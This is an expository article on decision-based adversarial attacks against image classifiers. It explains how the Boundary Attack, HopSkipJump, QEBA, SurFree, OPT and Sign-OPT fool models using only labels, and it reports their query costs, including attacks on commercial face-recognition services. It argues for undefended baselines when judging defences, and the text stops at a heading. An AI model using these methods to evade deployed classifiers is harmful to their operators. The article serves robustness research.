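# Decision-Based Attacks on Image Classifiers and the Use of Undefended Baselines to Judge Defences

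## Image classifiers, adversarial perturbations and attackers who see only the label

A decision-based attack searches for a small change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it, using only the label the classifier returns for each image submitted. Researchers use these attacks to learn what an outsider could do to a system whose inner workings are hidden. They also use them to test defences, which are changes to a classifier or its training meant to make it harder to fool. These tests produce an accuracy figure that is hard to interpret until someone has run the same attack on an undefended classifier.

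### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives each image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, has images 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so each image consists of 3,072 numbers. The classifier, now nearly always a neural network, uses these numbers to compute a score for each class. The scores add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities or as the model's confidence. The label is the class with the highest score. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) write the label as C(x) = arg max F_c(x), where F_c(x) is the score of class c for the image x.

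That last step discards the scores. A photograph that scores 0.99 for "cat" and one that scores 0.51 for "cat" and 0.49 for "dog" both get the label "cat", though a slight change to the second could switch its label to "dog".

Chen and colleagues measure how close an image is to changing label by subtracting the score of the original class from the highest score among the other classes. For the two photographs above, the difference is about −0.98 and −0.02. The label is "cat" when the difference is negative and something else when it is positive. The images for which it is zero form the decision boundary, a surface in the space of all possible images that separates those with different labels.

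An adversarial perturbation is a small change that moves an image across this surface while a person still sees the same picture. The altered image is called an adversarial example. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) give the example of a well-known network that correctly recognises a tiger cat but returns "bus" after a slight, specific change to the pixel values. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces the idea to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier, and dates the discovery of effective methods against neural networks to 2013.

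### How large a change, and to what end

"Small" needs a definition because an attacker free to change anything could replace the cat with a photograph of a bus. The literature mostly uses two measures of perturbation size. The ℓ2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single pixel value.

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ measures can rank two changes to an image in opposite orders. If an image has only four pixel values and they change by +3, −4, 0 and +12, the ℓ2 size of the change is √(9 + 16 + 0 + 144) = 13 and the ℓ∞ size is 12. If all four values change by 8 instead, the ℓ2 size rises to 16 but the ℓ∞ size falls to 8.

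Most papers rescale pixel values from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1. The common ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move every value up or down by at most 8 of the 255 steps, or about 0.031. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8 steps produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of about 1.74. The usual ℓ2 limit on the same images is 0.5, which allows a shift of little more than 2 steps in every value, or of 127 steps in one value if the rest stay unchanged.

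These limits on perturbation size are conventions. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that the limits match real threats poorly, since a real attacker has no reason to respect them. They defend the limits as well-defined, and think a model that fails within them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. No defence can work if the limit is too large. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, for example, an attacker can turn every image the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guess.

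Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives the cat any wrong label, such as dog, frog or truck, while a targeted attack needs one wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder, so stopping them is weaker evidence for a defence than stopping untargeted attacks. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, untargeted attacks can be almost too easy. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used targeted attacks there because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman hardly counts as a failure.

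### Four kinds of access

An attacker's options depend mostly on what they can see. An attacker with white-box access, meaning access to the whole model, would naturally use the gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's error grows as each pixel value rises. One backward pass through the network computes all 3,072 rates. The attacker then shifts each value in the direction that increases the error, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

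An attacker who cannot see the model's internals has black-box access. If the model returns scores, the attacker can approximate the gradient by making small changes to the image and measuring how the scores change. An attacker can also train a surrogate, a model that imitates the target, and use its gradients to find images that may also fool the target. A decision-based attacker queries the target directly and sees only the labels it returns.

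| Attacker | Sees | Needs | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | The whole model, including its weights | A copy of the model | Gradients that give no useful direction |
| Score-based | The confidence in each class, for every query | Many queries | Noisy or flattened scores |
| Surrogate-based | Nothing inside the target; in some versions, its labels | Suitable training data and the means to train a surrogate | Examples that fool the surrogate and fail on the target |
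| Decision-based | One label per query | Usually many more queries, and a starting image that already gets a wrong label | The number of queries; randomised answers |

These categories overlap a little. Some surrogate-based attackers query the target to label their training data, so Chen and colleagues classify surrogate-based attacks as decision-based. Brendel and colleagues keep the two separate because training a surrogate requires data that a purely decision-based attacker doesn't need. The separation is useful when reading results, since a defence may stop one kind of attacker but not the other.

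### Why label-only access matters

Many deployed systems output little more than a decision. A face-recognition lock reports a match or a mismatch. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Google Photos, which labels users' pictures without providing scores. Brendel and colleagues give self-driving cars and voice assistants as further examples, and say that scores are rarely accessible in practice.

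That last claim is too strong for commercial image-recognition services. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out that many of these services, including Google's Cloud Vision, return scores for the few most likely classes. Even Brendel and colleagues had to withhold the scores supplied by the company Clarifai from their own attack when they tested it on two of the company's models. Label-only access is therefore best treated as a demanding but realistic case. It is also the minimum access to consider, because an attacker who receives scores can always ignore them.

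### Why labels carry so little

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.90 for "cat", and the score drops to 0.89 when an attacker slightly brightens a patch of the image. An attacker who sees the scores learns that brightening this patch helps, but one who sees only the label gets "cat" both times and learns almost nothing. At nearly every point in the space of images, a small step in any direction leaves the label unchanged.

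Near the decision boundary, however, a small step may or may not flip the label, so each label shows the attacker which side of the boundary the step landed on. Close up, the boundary looks almost flat, and about half of all small random steps land on each side. By collecting many of these labels, the attacker can work out which way the boundary faces and therefore which direction to move. Chen and colleagues rely on this kind of estimate, which holds only near the boundary, so their method has to return there after every step. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues, the first decision-based method to work on large collections of natural images, also follows the boundary. It starts from an image that already has a wrong label and moves in small steps along the boundary towards the original image.

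Ilyas and colleagues measured how many more queries an attacker needs when a classifier reveals less, using targeted attacks on one ImageNet classifier with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. The median attack took 11,550 queries with all the scores available, 49,624 with only the top label and its score, and about 2.7 million with the label alone. The success rate changed much less, falling from 99.2% with all the scores to 90% with the label alone, although the label-only figure comes from just 100 images. Clarifai then charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries. At that rate, the median label-only attack would cost about $6,500 and the median attack with full scores under $30.

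Later methods need far fewer queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) still says that decision-based attacks need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, while NIST cites recent black-box techniques that typically need fewer than 1,000. The aims and limits behind such figures vary, so they do not form a single trend. Queries also differ in their consequences for the attacker. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) notes that a filter for harmful content may slow down or suspend an account whose submissions it flags, and that existing decision-based attacks submit a great many images that would be flagged. The query budget, the number of images an attacker may submit while attacking one original, is therefore as much a part of a test as the perturbation limit.

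### Accuracy with and without an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still labels correctly after a stated attack with a stated perturbation limit and query budget. If a model labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and still labels 600 correctly after the attack, its clean accuracy is 95% and its accuracy under attack is 60%. The 50 images it got wrong from the start count as errors in both figures.

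A defended model includes some measure against adversarial examples. The best-studied measure is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to label them correctly. An undefended baseline is a model trained in the ordinary way that is otherwise like the defended one and is tested with the same attack.

On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, the ordinary network for CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and an accuracy of 0.0% under attack with the 8/255 perturbation limit. The top model in April 2026, a larger network with adversarial training, has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and an accuracy of 73.71% under attack. The leaderboard's standard test combines four attacks, mostly gradient-based and none of them decision-based, so the ordinary network's 0.0% does not apply to an attacker who sees only labels and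 has a fixed number of queries. An undefended model can keep a good part of its accuracy under a weaker attack.

### Gradient masking

A defence can also score well by disabling the attack without fixing the weakness. Suppose a classifier takes a single number and returns "cat" below 0.5 and "dog" above, and its score for "dog" rises smoothly as the number grows. An attacker at 0.48 can follow the gradient upwards until the label changes. If the smooth rise is replaced with a sudden jump at 0.5, every input keeps its label, but the gradient at 0.48 is zero and the gradient-based attack fails. An attacker who submits 0.51 and reads only the label still gets "dog".

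This is gradient masking, which makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without moving the decision boundary much further from the data. It can be deliberate or accidental. Athalye and colleagues describe three common causes. A defence may contain a step with no usable gradient, such as the jump above. It may randomise its computation, so that each gradient is valid for only one random draw. Or it may chain together so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as able to withstand attackers with full access to the model, and found that seven depended on such effects. Using attacks designed to get around the masking, they broke six of the seven completely and one partly. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still lists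 gradient masking among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and then fails.

Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2021) remark in *Beware the Black-Box* that in cryptology, a scheme that is secure against someone who knows more is also secure against someone who knows less. In tests of image classifiers, masking can produce the opposite result, in which a defence holds against attackers who have the whole model but fails against attackers who see only labels. Someone with the whole model can also run a label-only attack, so such a defence was never secure against an attacker with full knowledge. It had only survived the particular gradient-based attacks that its designers tried. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend including at least one decision-based attack in any evaluation, and treat its success where gradient-based attacks fail as strong evidence of masking. This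 check can miss masking, however, because a model that answers at random can confuse decision-based attacks as well.

Suppose a defended model keeps 60% accuracy under a decision-based attack. If a matching undefended network drops to 5% under the same attack, with the same perturbation limit and query budget, the defence probably explains the difference. If the undefended network keeps 57%, the attack was weak, and the model would have kept nearly all of its accuracy without the defence. Readers often cannot tell from published results which case applies. Bunzel (2026) finds in *VanillaBench* that papers on defended models seldom give figures for the corresponding undefended model, even for clean accuracy. Where he could match the architecture exactly, adversarial training had lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset and the perturbation limit.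 Accuracy under attack is harder to compare because it also depends on the attack.

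## Attacks that move along the decision boundary

Gradient-based attacks usually start from the original image and change it until its label changes. A decision-based attack uses only the predicted label, which stays the same until the image crosses the decision boundary and so doesn't show which direction to move. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues therefore starts from a wrongly labelled image and moves it towards the original.

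### The Boundary Attack step by step

An untargeted attack starts from noise. The attacker draws every pixel value at random between 0 and 255, and draws again if the classifier returns the original label. A targeted attack can start from any image that the classifier puts in the target class. For example, an attacker who wants a cat labelled as a Dalmatian can start from a photograph of a Dalmatian.

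Each round then consists of two moves. The attacker first moves the image sideways by adding random noise, scaled to a fraction δ of the current distance from the original, and adjusting the result so that the distance stays the same. The attacker then moves the image straight towards the original by a fraction ε of the distance. If the new image still gets a wrong label, the attacker keeps it, and otherwise goes back to the previous one. If the distance is 10 and ε is 1%, a successful round shortens the distance to 9.9, and halving it takes 69 successful rounds.

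The attack includes a sideways move because an image close to the boundary can't move far inwards before its label flips back. A random sideways move sometimes lands deeper in the wrongly labelled region, which leaves room for the move inwards.

The attack adjusts both fractions as it runs. It also queries the classifier after the sideways move and tracks how often the label stays wrong. If δ is small enough for the boundary to look flat, this happens about half the time. If the share is much lower, δ is too large and the attack reduces it. If the share is near or above one half, the attack can increase δ. It adjusts ε similarly, based on how many inward moves succeed. Near the original image, the boundary flattens out and ε has to shrink for the attack to make any progress, and the attack has converged once ε approaches zero.

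The attack may not have found the closest possible adversarial image. Brendel and colleagues ran it ten times on one photograph, and it settled on essentially two different perturbations of similar size.

### Small perturbations at a high price

Brendel and colleagues compared the attack with three gradient-based attacks on undefended networks. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and looks for the smallest step along it that changes the label. DeepFool repeatedly treats the boundaries with the other classes as flat and steps towards the nearest. The Carlini and Wagner attack refines a perturbation over thousands of gradient steps. The test used 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, 1,000 from MNIST (a set of small grey images of handwritten digits) and 250 from ImageNet. The table gives the median squared ℓ2 size of the perturbation, divided by the number of pixel values, in millionths.

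| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, VGG-19 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 42,000 | 25 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| DeepFool | 4,300 | 5.8 | 0.19 | 0.075 | 0.052 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 2,200 | 7.5 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.076 |
| Boundary Attack | 3,600 | 5.6 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.065 |

These are squared sizes, which exaggerates the differences. On each of the five networks, the square roots of the Boundary Attack's figures were at most 28% larger than those of the best gradient-based attack, and on CIFAR-10 they were the smallest of all. The Carlini and Wagner attack ran with its default settings, so more tuning might have improved its figures. In targeted attacks, the Boundary Attack's perturbations were about 5% larger than Carlini and Wagner's on CIFAR-10 and about 32% larger on VGG-19.

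If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the CIFAR-10 score corresponds to an ℓ2 perturbation of about 0.13, well below the usual limit of 0.5. An undefended network therefore offers little protection against a label-only attacker who can submit as many images as they like.

The drawback of the Boundary Attack is the number of queries it needs. On ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images, DeepFool needed about 7 forward passes through the network and 37 backward passes, and Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 16,000 of each. The Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million forward passes to converge, each of which is a query. An attacker who only wants a change too small to see can stop much earlier. In a targeted example, people could clearly recognise a cat in the image after about 10,000 queries, while the network still returned "Dalmatian".

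Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognises more than 500 brands and one that recognises more than 10,000 celebrities. They cropped photographs to 100 by 100 pixels and counted an attack as successful if the model gave a different name or none. For a few images, such as one of a Shell logo, they found perturbations as small as those for the ImageNet networks. For most, the score was between 0.001 and 0.01, which corresponds to a typical change of 8 to 25 of the 255 steps in every pixel value and leaves slightly visible noise in some images. Clarifai's models were clearly harder to attack, but the reason can't be determined from this test, because it covered only several hand-picked images, gave no success rate, and nobody outside the company had a comparable model to test alongside Clarifai's.

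### HopSkipJump

In the Boundary Attack, a failed move uses up a query and leaves the attacker where they were, even though the returned label shows that the boundary lies in that direction. HopSkipJump, by Chen and colleagues, uses the labels that the Boundary Attack discards.

It needs a wrongly labelled image to start from. For an untargeted attack, Chen and colleagues blend the original with random noise and increase the share of noise until the label changes. For a targeted attack, they pick a random test image from the target class. Each round then has three steps:

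1. A binary search along the line between the current image and the original. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps whichever half contains the change of label, and repeats until the image lies just on the wrongly labelled side of the boundary.
2. An estimate of the boundary's normal, the direction that points straight across it. The attacker submits many copies of the image, each with a tiny random change called a probe, and combines the labels.
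3. A step along the estimated normal, deeper into the wrongly labelled region. Its length is at first the current distance from the original divided by √t in round t. If the new image gets the original label, the attacker halves the step until it no longer does.

The third step moves the image further past the boundary, which lets the next round's binary search bring it closer to the original. Unlike the Boundary Attack, this attack also has an ℓ∞ version. That version uses only the sign of each coordinate of the estimated normal, and its binary search limits how far any single pixel value may differ from the original.

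In *SurFree*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020) point out that these techniques predate the work on adversarial examples. Researchers used them from 1997 onwards against watermark detectors, programs that report only whether an image contains a hidden mark. HopSkipJump closely resembles one such attack from 2006.

### Estimating the normal from labels

Let x be an image on the boundary, u₁ to u_B random directions of length 1, and δ the length of the probes. Let φ be +1 when a probe gets a wrong label (the target label, in a targeted attack) and −1 when it doesn't. The estimate is the average of label times direction:

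(1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

A probe that succeeds counts as a vote for its own direction, and one that fails as a vote for the opposite direction.

In a two-coordinate example, the image sits on a decision boundary, and the label becomes wrong when the first coordinate is positive. Probes in the directions (0.6, 0.8), (−0.6, 0.8), (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, −0.6) return +1, −1, +1 and −1, where +1 means a wrong label and −1 a correct one. Multiplying each direction by its result gives (0.6, 0.8), (0.6, −0.8), (0.8, −0.6) and (0.8, 0.6). Their average, (0.7, 0), points straight across the boundary because the contributions of the second coordinate, which has no effect on the label, cancel.

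The cancellation is less complete if the image sits slightly inside the wrongly labelled region, as it does after a binary search. If the second probe also returns +, the average becomes (0.4, 0.4), which is 45 degrees away from the perpendicular to the boundary. If all four probes return +, the average is (0, 0.1), which points along the boundary and reflects only which probes the attacker happened to draw.

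Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the mean label from each label before multiplying, and divide by B − 1 instead of B. When all four labels are +, every difference is zero and the false direction disappears. With three + and one −, the mean is 0.5, the adjusted labels are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5, and the estimate is about (0.53, 0.47), which is 41 degrees off. The gain is small, but four probes are very few. The subtraction doesn't change the estimate's expected value, and Chen and colleagues prove that it reduces the random scatter when the labels are uneven enough, which roughly means that their mean is large compared with 1/√B.

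### How long a probe should be

A long probe can reach places where the boundary has curved away, and its label then gives little information about the boundary's direction at x. Chen and colleagues bound the resulting error by a quantity that grows with the square of the probe length. Probes can also be too short, because the binary search never puts the image exactly on the boundary. If they cannot cross the remaining gap, nearly all of them return the same label and the attacker learns almost nothing.

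This happens sooner in high dimensions because a random direction is almost parallel to the boundary. In d dimensions, a random probe of length δ typically moves only about δ/√d perpendicular to the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, that is about 1/55 of the probe's length.

The attack sets the probe length to 1/d of the distance from the original. In the ℓ2 version, it stops the binary search when the gap is below 1/(d√d) of that distance. For a CIFAR-10 image at distance 1, a probe has length 1/3,072 and typically moves about 1/170,000 perpendicular to the boundary, and the search leaves a gap of at most about the same size. Each query halves the interval, so 18 queries are enough to reach this precision.

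Chen and colleagues tested their choice of probe length on a CIFAR-10 network by comparing the estimates with the true gradient. Probes 10 or 100 times longer or shorter gave less accurate directions on average, and subtracting the mean label helped most when the length was poorly chosen. However, the formula given for this test produces probes ten times as long as those from the formula in the main text, so the best constant remains uncertain.

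Most of the queries are probes, with 100√t of them in round t. A limit of 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10 therefore allows about five rounds, and a limit of 20,000 allows about forty.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the procedure converges, but only for an easier problem with two classes and an attacker who knows the true gradient. In that setting, it approaches a point where the line to the original meets the boundary at a right angle. The nearest boundary point has this property, but other points may too. The proof also requires steps that shrink as t^(−q), with q strictly between 1/2 and 1, whereas the attack uses q = 1/2, which the proof does not cover. They chose this value because it did best among several schedules in an experiment.

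### What the estimate saves

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack and with OPT, an attack that searches for the direction in which the boundary is nearest. They used 1,000 correctly labelled images from CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance from the original image after a given number of queries, for untargeted attacks on undefended ResNets.

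| Data and attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, OPT | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, OPT | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| ImageNet, HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump's median distance from the original image is about a fifth of the Boundary Attack's at 1,000 queries, an eleventh at 5,000 and half at 20,000. The Boundary Attack's median distance barely falls between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, then falls by more than half by 20,000.

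These medians matter for testing defences because HopSkipJump, with 1,000 queries and the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5, failed on about half or more of the images even though the CIFAR-10 network was undefended. The Boundary Attack's median with 1,000 queries was more than five times the limit. With 20,000 queries, both attacks' medians were well below it. The ℓ∞ results followed the same pattern. HopSkipJump kept every pixel value within 8/255 of the original for around 70% of the images with 1,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack needed 20,000 to reach that share.

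Targeted attacks need more queries than untargeted ones. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump's median perturbation fell from 2.53 after 1,000 queries to 0.21 after 20,000. On ImageNet it fell from 72 to 11, which is still visible. Chen and colleagues suspect that starting from an arbitrary image of the target class can leave the attack stuck at a poor solution.

The HopSkipJump paper also compares its attack with attacks that use gradients. On CIFAR-10, targeted HopSkipJump matched the average of 0.33 for Carlini and Wagner's attack after 5,000 to 10,000 queries. On ImageNet, the paper reports a match after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but it compares untargeted HopSkipJump with a targeted gradient-based attack, which had the harder task.

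Rossi (2022), in *DeltaBound Attack*, found a similar gap on another undefended CIFAR-10 network. After 1,000 queries, the average ℓ2 distance over 100 images was 0.72 for HopSkipJump and 4.55 for the Boundary Attack, while Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses gradients, reached 0.11. On ImageNet, the three figures were 10.70, 34.22 and 0.45. At small query budgets, then, attacks without gradients still produce much larger perturbations.

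### Fewer directions to search

Both attacks choose a random change for each pixel independently. An image can be described as a sum of wave patterns, from broad, gradual changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine grain (high frequencies). *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) draws the Boundary Attack's noise from the low frequencies only. A larger share of these directions leads to wrongly labelled images, so the attack wastes fewer queries on failed moves. The paper also fixes the sideways step at a large value, which halves the number of queries, presumably because the attack no longer has to test that step separately.

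*QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to HopSkipJump. The paper first calculates how poor the ordinary estimate of the normal is, using the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction. The cosine is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for one at right angles to the truth. With B probes in m dimensions, the expected cosine is about c√(B/m), where c lies between 0.64 and 1. An ImageNet image has 150,528 pixel values, so 100 probes give a cosine of only about 0.02, or an angle of almost 89 degrees, which is barely better than a random direction but still enough for HopSkipJump to make progress.

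If the attacker draws the probes from a smaller space of n dimensions, the expected cosine becomes cρ√(B/n), where ρ is the share of the true direction's length that lies in that space. A smaller n helps only if ρ stays large. Choosing the space at random gains nothing, because ρ falls as fast as √(B/n) rises. Li and colleagues found that a well-chosen space with a sixteenth of the dimensions kept ρ at 0.5. By their formula, this doubles the cosine to about 0.04, although they put it at about 0.06.

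They tried three such spaces. The first consists of coarse random patterns enlarged to full size, and the second of low frequencies. For the third, they computed gradients on 280,000 images with five other networks and took the main directions in which those gradients varied. The third space did no better than the other two, and an attacker needs suitable images and trained networks to build it.

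Li and colleagues tested targeted attacks on 50 pairs of ImageNet images, counting an attack as successful if the mean squared change was at most 0.001, which corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. HopSkipJump succeeded for 16% of the pairs after 5,000 queries, 50% after 10,000 and 84% after 20,000. The low-frequency version of QEBA succeeded for 42%, 76% and 96% at the same query counts. QEBA needed roughly half as many queries as HopSkipJump to succeed for about half the pairs.

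Li and colleagues also attacked face-recognition services from Face++ and Microsoft, where rounding caused a problem that laboratory tests avoid. Online services accept only whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, while the attacks assume that a value can change by any amount. For an ImageNet image at distance 10, HopSkipJump's formula gives a probe about 0.00007 long in total, but a single step in one pixel value has length 0.004, so rounding changes the image far more than the probe does. Li and colleagues therefore average the changes that remain after rounding instead of those the attacker intended. HopSkipJump's images for Face++ still showed two pairs of eyes after more than 6,000 queries. QEBA's perturbations were smaller and smoother, but each service was tested on only one pair of images.

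### Using the shape of the boundary

*GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) relies on the observation that the decision boundary is nearly flat close to ordinary images. If it were perfectly flat, the shortest path across it from the original image would follow the boundary's normal. The attack therefore estimates the normal at a boundary point, much as HopSkipJump does, and then searches from the original image along that direction until the label changes. A good estimate leads almost directly to the nearest boundary point, so the attack needs fewer rounds. It also uses few queries in the early rounds and more in each later one. Rahmati and colleagues prove that the ℓ2 version converges to the smallest perturbation if the boundary's curvature is bounded.

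SurFree drops the gradient estimate. HopSkipJump submits a hundred or more queries for each estimate, during which the distance to the original image does not shrink, and Maho and colleagues asked whether those queries would be better used to try new directions. Their method uses a circle whose diameter is the line from the original image to the current boundary point. If the boundary is a straight line through that point, the point on it nearest to the original lies on the circle, whatever the line's slope.

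The attacker picks a random direction at right angles to the diameter, which fixes the plane of the circle, and tries a few points along the circle on either side. If one of them is misclassified, a binary search finds the furthest point along the circle that is still misclassified. Moving through an angle θ multiplies the distance by cos θ, so a move of 30 degrees, the largest the attack tries at first, shortens it by 13%. If no point works, the attacker has used a few queries and draws another direction.

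Maho and colleagues compared four attacks on an undefended ResNet-18, using 350 ImageNet images and the same starting images for each attack. The table shows how often each attack found an adversarial image within an ℓ2 distance of 10 of the original image, which typically means changing each pixel value by 6 or 7 on the 0–255 scale.

| Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
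| HopSkipJump | 13% | 23% | 40% |
| GeoDA | 25% | 52% | 70% |
| QEBA | 32% | 46% | 69% |
| SurFree | 44% | 57% | 73% |

With 1,000 queries and this limit, the same undefended network withstands HopSkipJump on 77% of the images and SurFree on 43%. A defended model that scored 77% against HopSkipJump in this setting would have shown no benefit from its defence.

SurFree leads only at small query budgets. QEBA overtakes it at around 3,750 queries, and after 10,000 the average distance was 2.09 for QEBA, 2.72 for SurFree, 3.48 for HopSkipJump and 4.63 for GeoDA. Geometry also explains only part of SurFree's lead. SurFree draws its directions from low-frequency patterns in small blocks of the image and adapts them to the image's content. When Maho and colleagues let it draw freely from all pixels, its average distance after 1,000 queries rose from 10.22 to 17.20. HopSkipJump always worked with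 all pixels, so its success rates were low partly because it didn't use low-frequency patterns.

Comparing results across papers is even harder. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) surveyed 20 recent black-box attacks and found that new attack papers often leave out other leading methods. It argues that success rates are comparable only if the attackers worked under the same constraints.

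More recent attacks no longer assume that the boundary is flat. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, note that the boundaries of modern networks have narrow, sharply curved regions where this assumption fails. An attack called CGBA handles these regions by estimating the normal and then searching along a semicircle that is certain to meet the boundary, whatever its curvature. Khine and colleagues run the same search on a compressed code for the image, produced by an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and rebuild them. They rebuild the image from the original code and from an altered one, then add only the difference between the two to the original image, which keeps most of the autoencoder's blur out of the result. In targeted attacks on a ResNet-50, they report perturbations six times smaller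 than those of earlier methods. The attacker must first train the autoencoder, though one trained on ImageNet also worked for photographs of faces and places.

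## Attacks that search for the direction of the nearest boundary

HopSkipJump and its relatives start from a wrongly labelled image and bring it closer to the original. A second family of attacks searches over directions from the original image, where a direction is a set of fixed proportions in which the pixel values change. If an attacker keeps enlarging the change in one direction, the label usually flips at some point. The distance to that point is written g(d), where d now stands for the direction and not the number of dimensions. The attacker looks for the direction with the smallest g(d), because the smallest perturbation that flips the label lies in that direction.

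Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) introduced this formulation in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, with an attack called OPT. For an image x with label y and a direction d, they define g(d) as the smallest r > 0 for which the classifier gives x + r·d/‖d‖ a label other than y, where ‖d‖ is the length of d. In a targeted attack, g(d) is the smallest r > 0 for which the classifier gives the target label.

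### A distance that responds to small changes

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, and a and b are the changes to them, so the original image is at (0, 0). The label flips where 3a + b exceeds 6. Small changes to the original image don't change its label, but small changes of direction change g, the distance to the boundary. The boundary is 2 away along the direction (1, 0), 1.945 away along (1, 0.1), and 2.079 away along (1, −0.1). Turning slightly towards positive b therefore shortens the distance. An attacker who keeps turning that way until the distance stops shrinking reaches the direction (3, 1), where the boundary is nearest, at a distance of 1.897.

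Cheng and colleagues show with small examples that g is usually continuous, so a slight change in direction changes the distance to the boundary only slightly. However, g can jump where a ray narrowly misses an isolated region of misclassified images. Since g depends only on labels, it is also defined for classifiers without a gradient. Cheng and colleagues used OPT against gradient boosted decision trees, which combine many yes-or-no rules, and found imperceptible perturbations within 30,000 queries.

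### Estimating the slope from labels

The attacker has to measure g with queries. OPT starts from the distance it found for the previous direction and lengthens or shortens it by 1% at a time, until it has one point with the original label and one with a wrong label. A binary search between the two then locates the boundary. After measuring g for the current direction d and for a slightly turned direction d + βu, where u is random and β is small, OPT estimates the slope as

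(g(d + βu) − g(d)) / β · u

In the example, turning (1, 0) by 0.1 towards b gives (1.945 − 2)/0.1 = −0.55, so the distance falls as b rises. OPT averages this estimate over 20 random directions and turns d against the average to shorten the distance.

These measurements have to be precise. If the turn in the example is 0.005 instead of 0.1, g changes by only about 0.003. A search that starts from an interval of 0.02 (1% of the distance) needs eight halvings to get the error below 0.0001, plus at least two queries to find the interval. At ten queries per measurement, measuring 20 directions takes about 200 queries, and OPT then uses more to choose how far to turn.

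OPT still needed fewer queries than the Boundary Attack. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, its average ℓ2 distance was 0.145 after about 134,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack's was 0.150 after about 220,000. Cheng and colleagues prove that OPT approaches a direction where the slope of g is zero if g is smooth. Their bound on the number of rounds this takes grows in proportion to the number of pixel values.

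Sign-OPT, a successor from 2020, records only whether a turn makes the distance longer or shorter, which takes a single query. The attacker tests the turned direction at the old distance. If the label there is wrong, the boundary is now closer, and if it is still the original label, the boundary is farther away. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, write the result as −1 for closer and +1 for farther. In the example, the point at distance 2 along (1, 0.1) is about (1.990, 0.199), where 3a + b is 6.17, so the label is wrong and the result is −1. Along (1, −0.1), the sum is 5.77 and the result is +1.

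Sign-OPT multiplies each random direction by its result, adds up the products and turns d in the opposite direction to the sum. It typically tests 200 directions per round, according to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). This takes roughly as many queries as OPT needs to test 20, although each test provides less information. HopSkipJump makes a similar estimate, but it tests points around a point on the boundary, whereas Sign-OPT tests rays from the original image.

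### RayS

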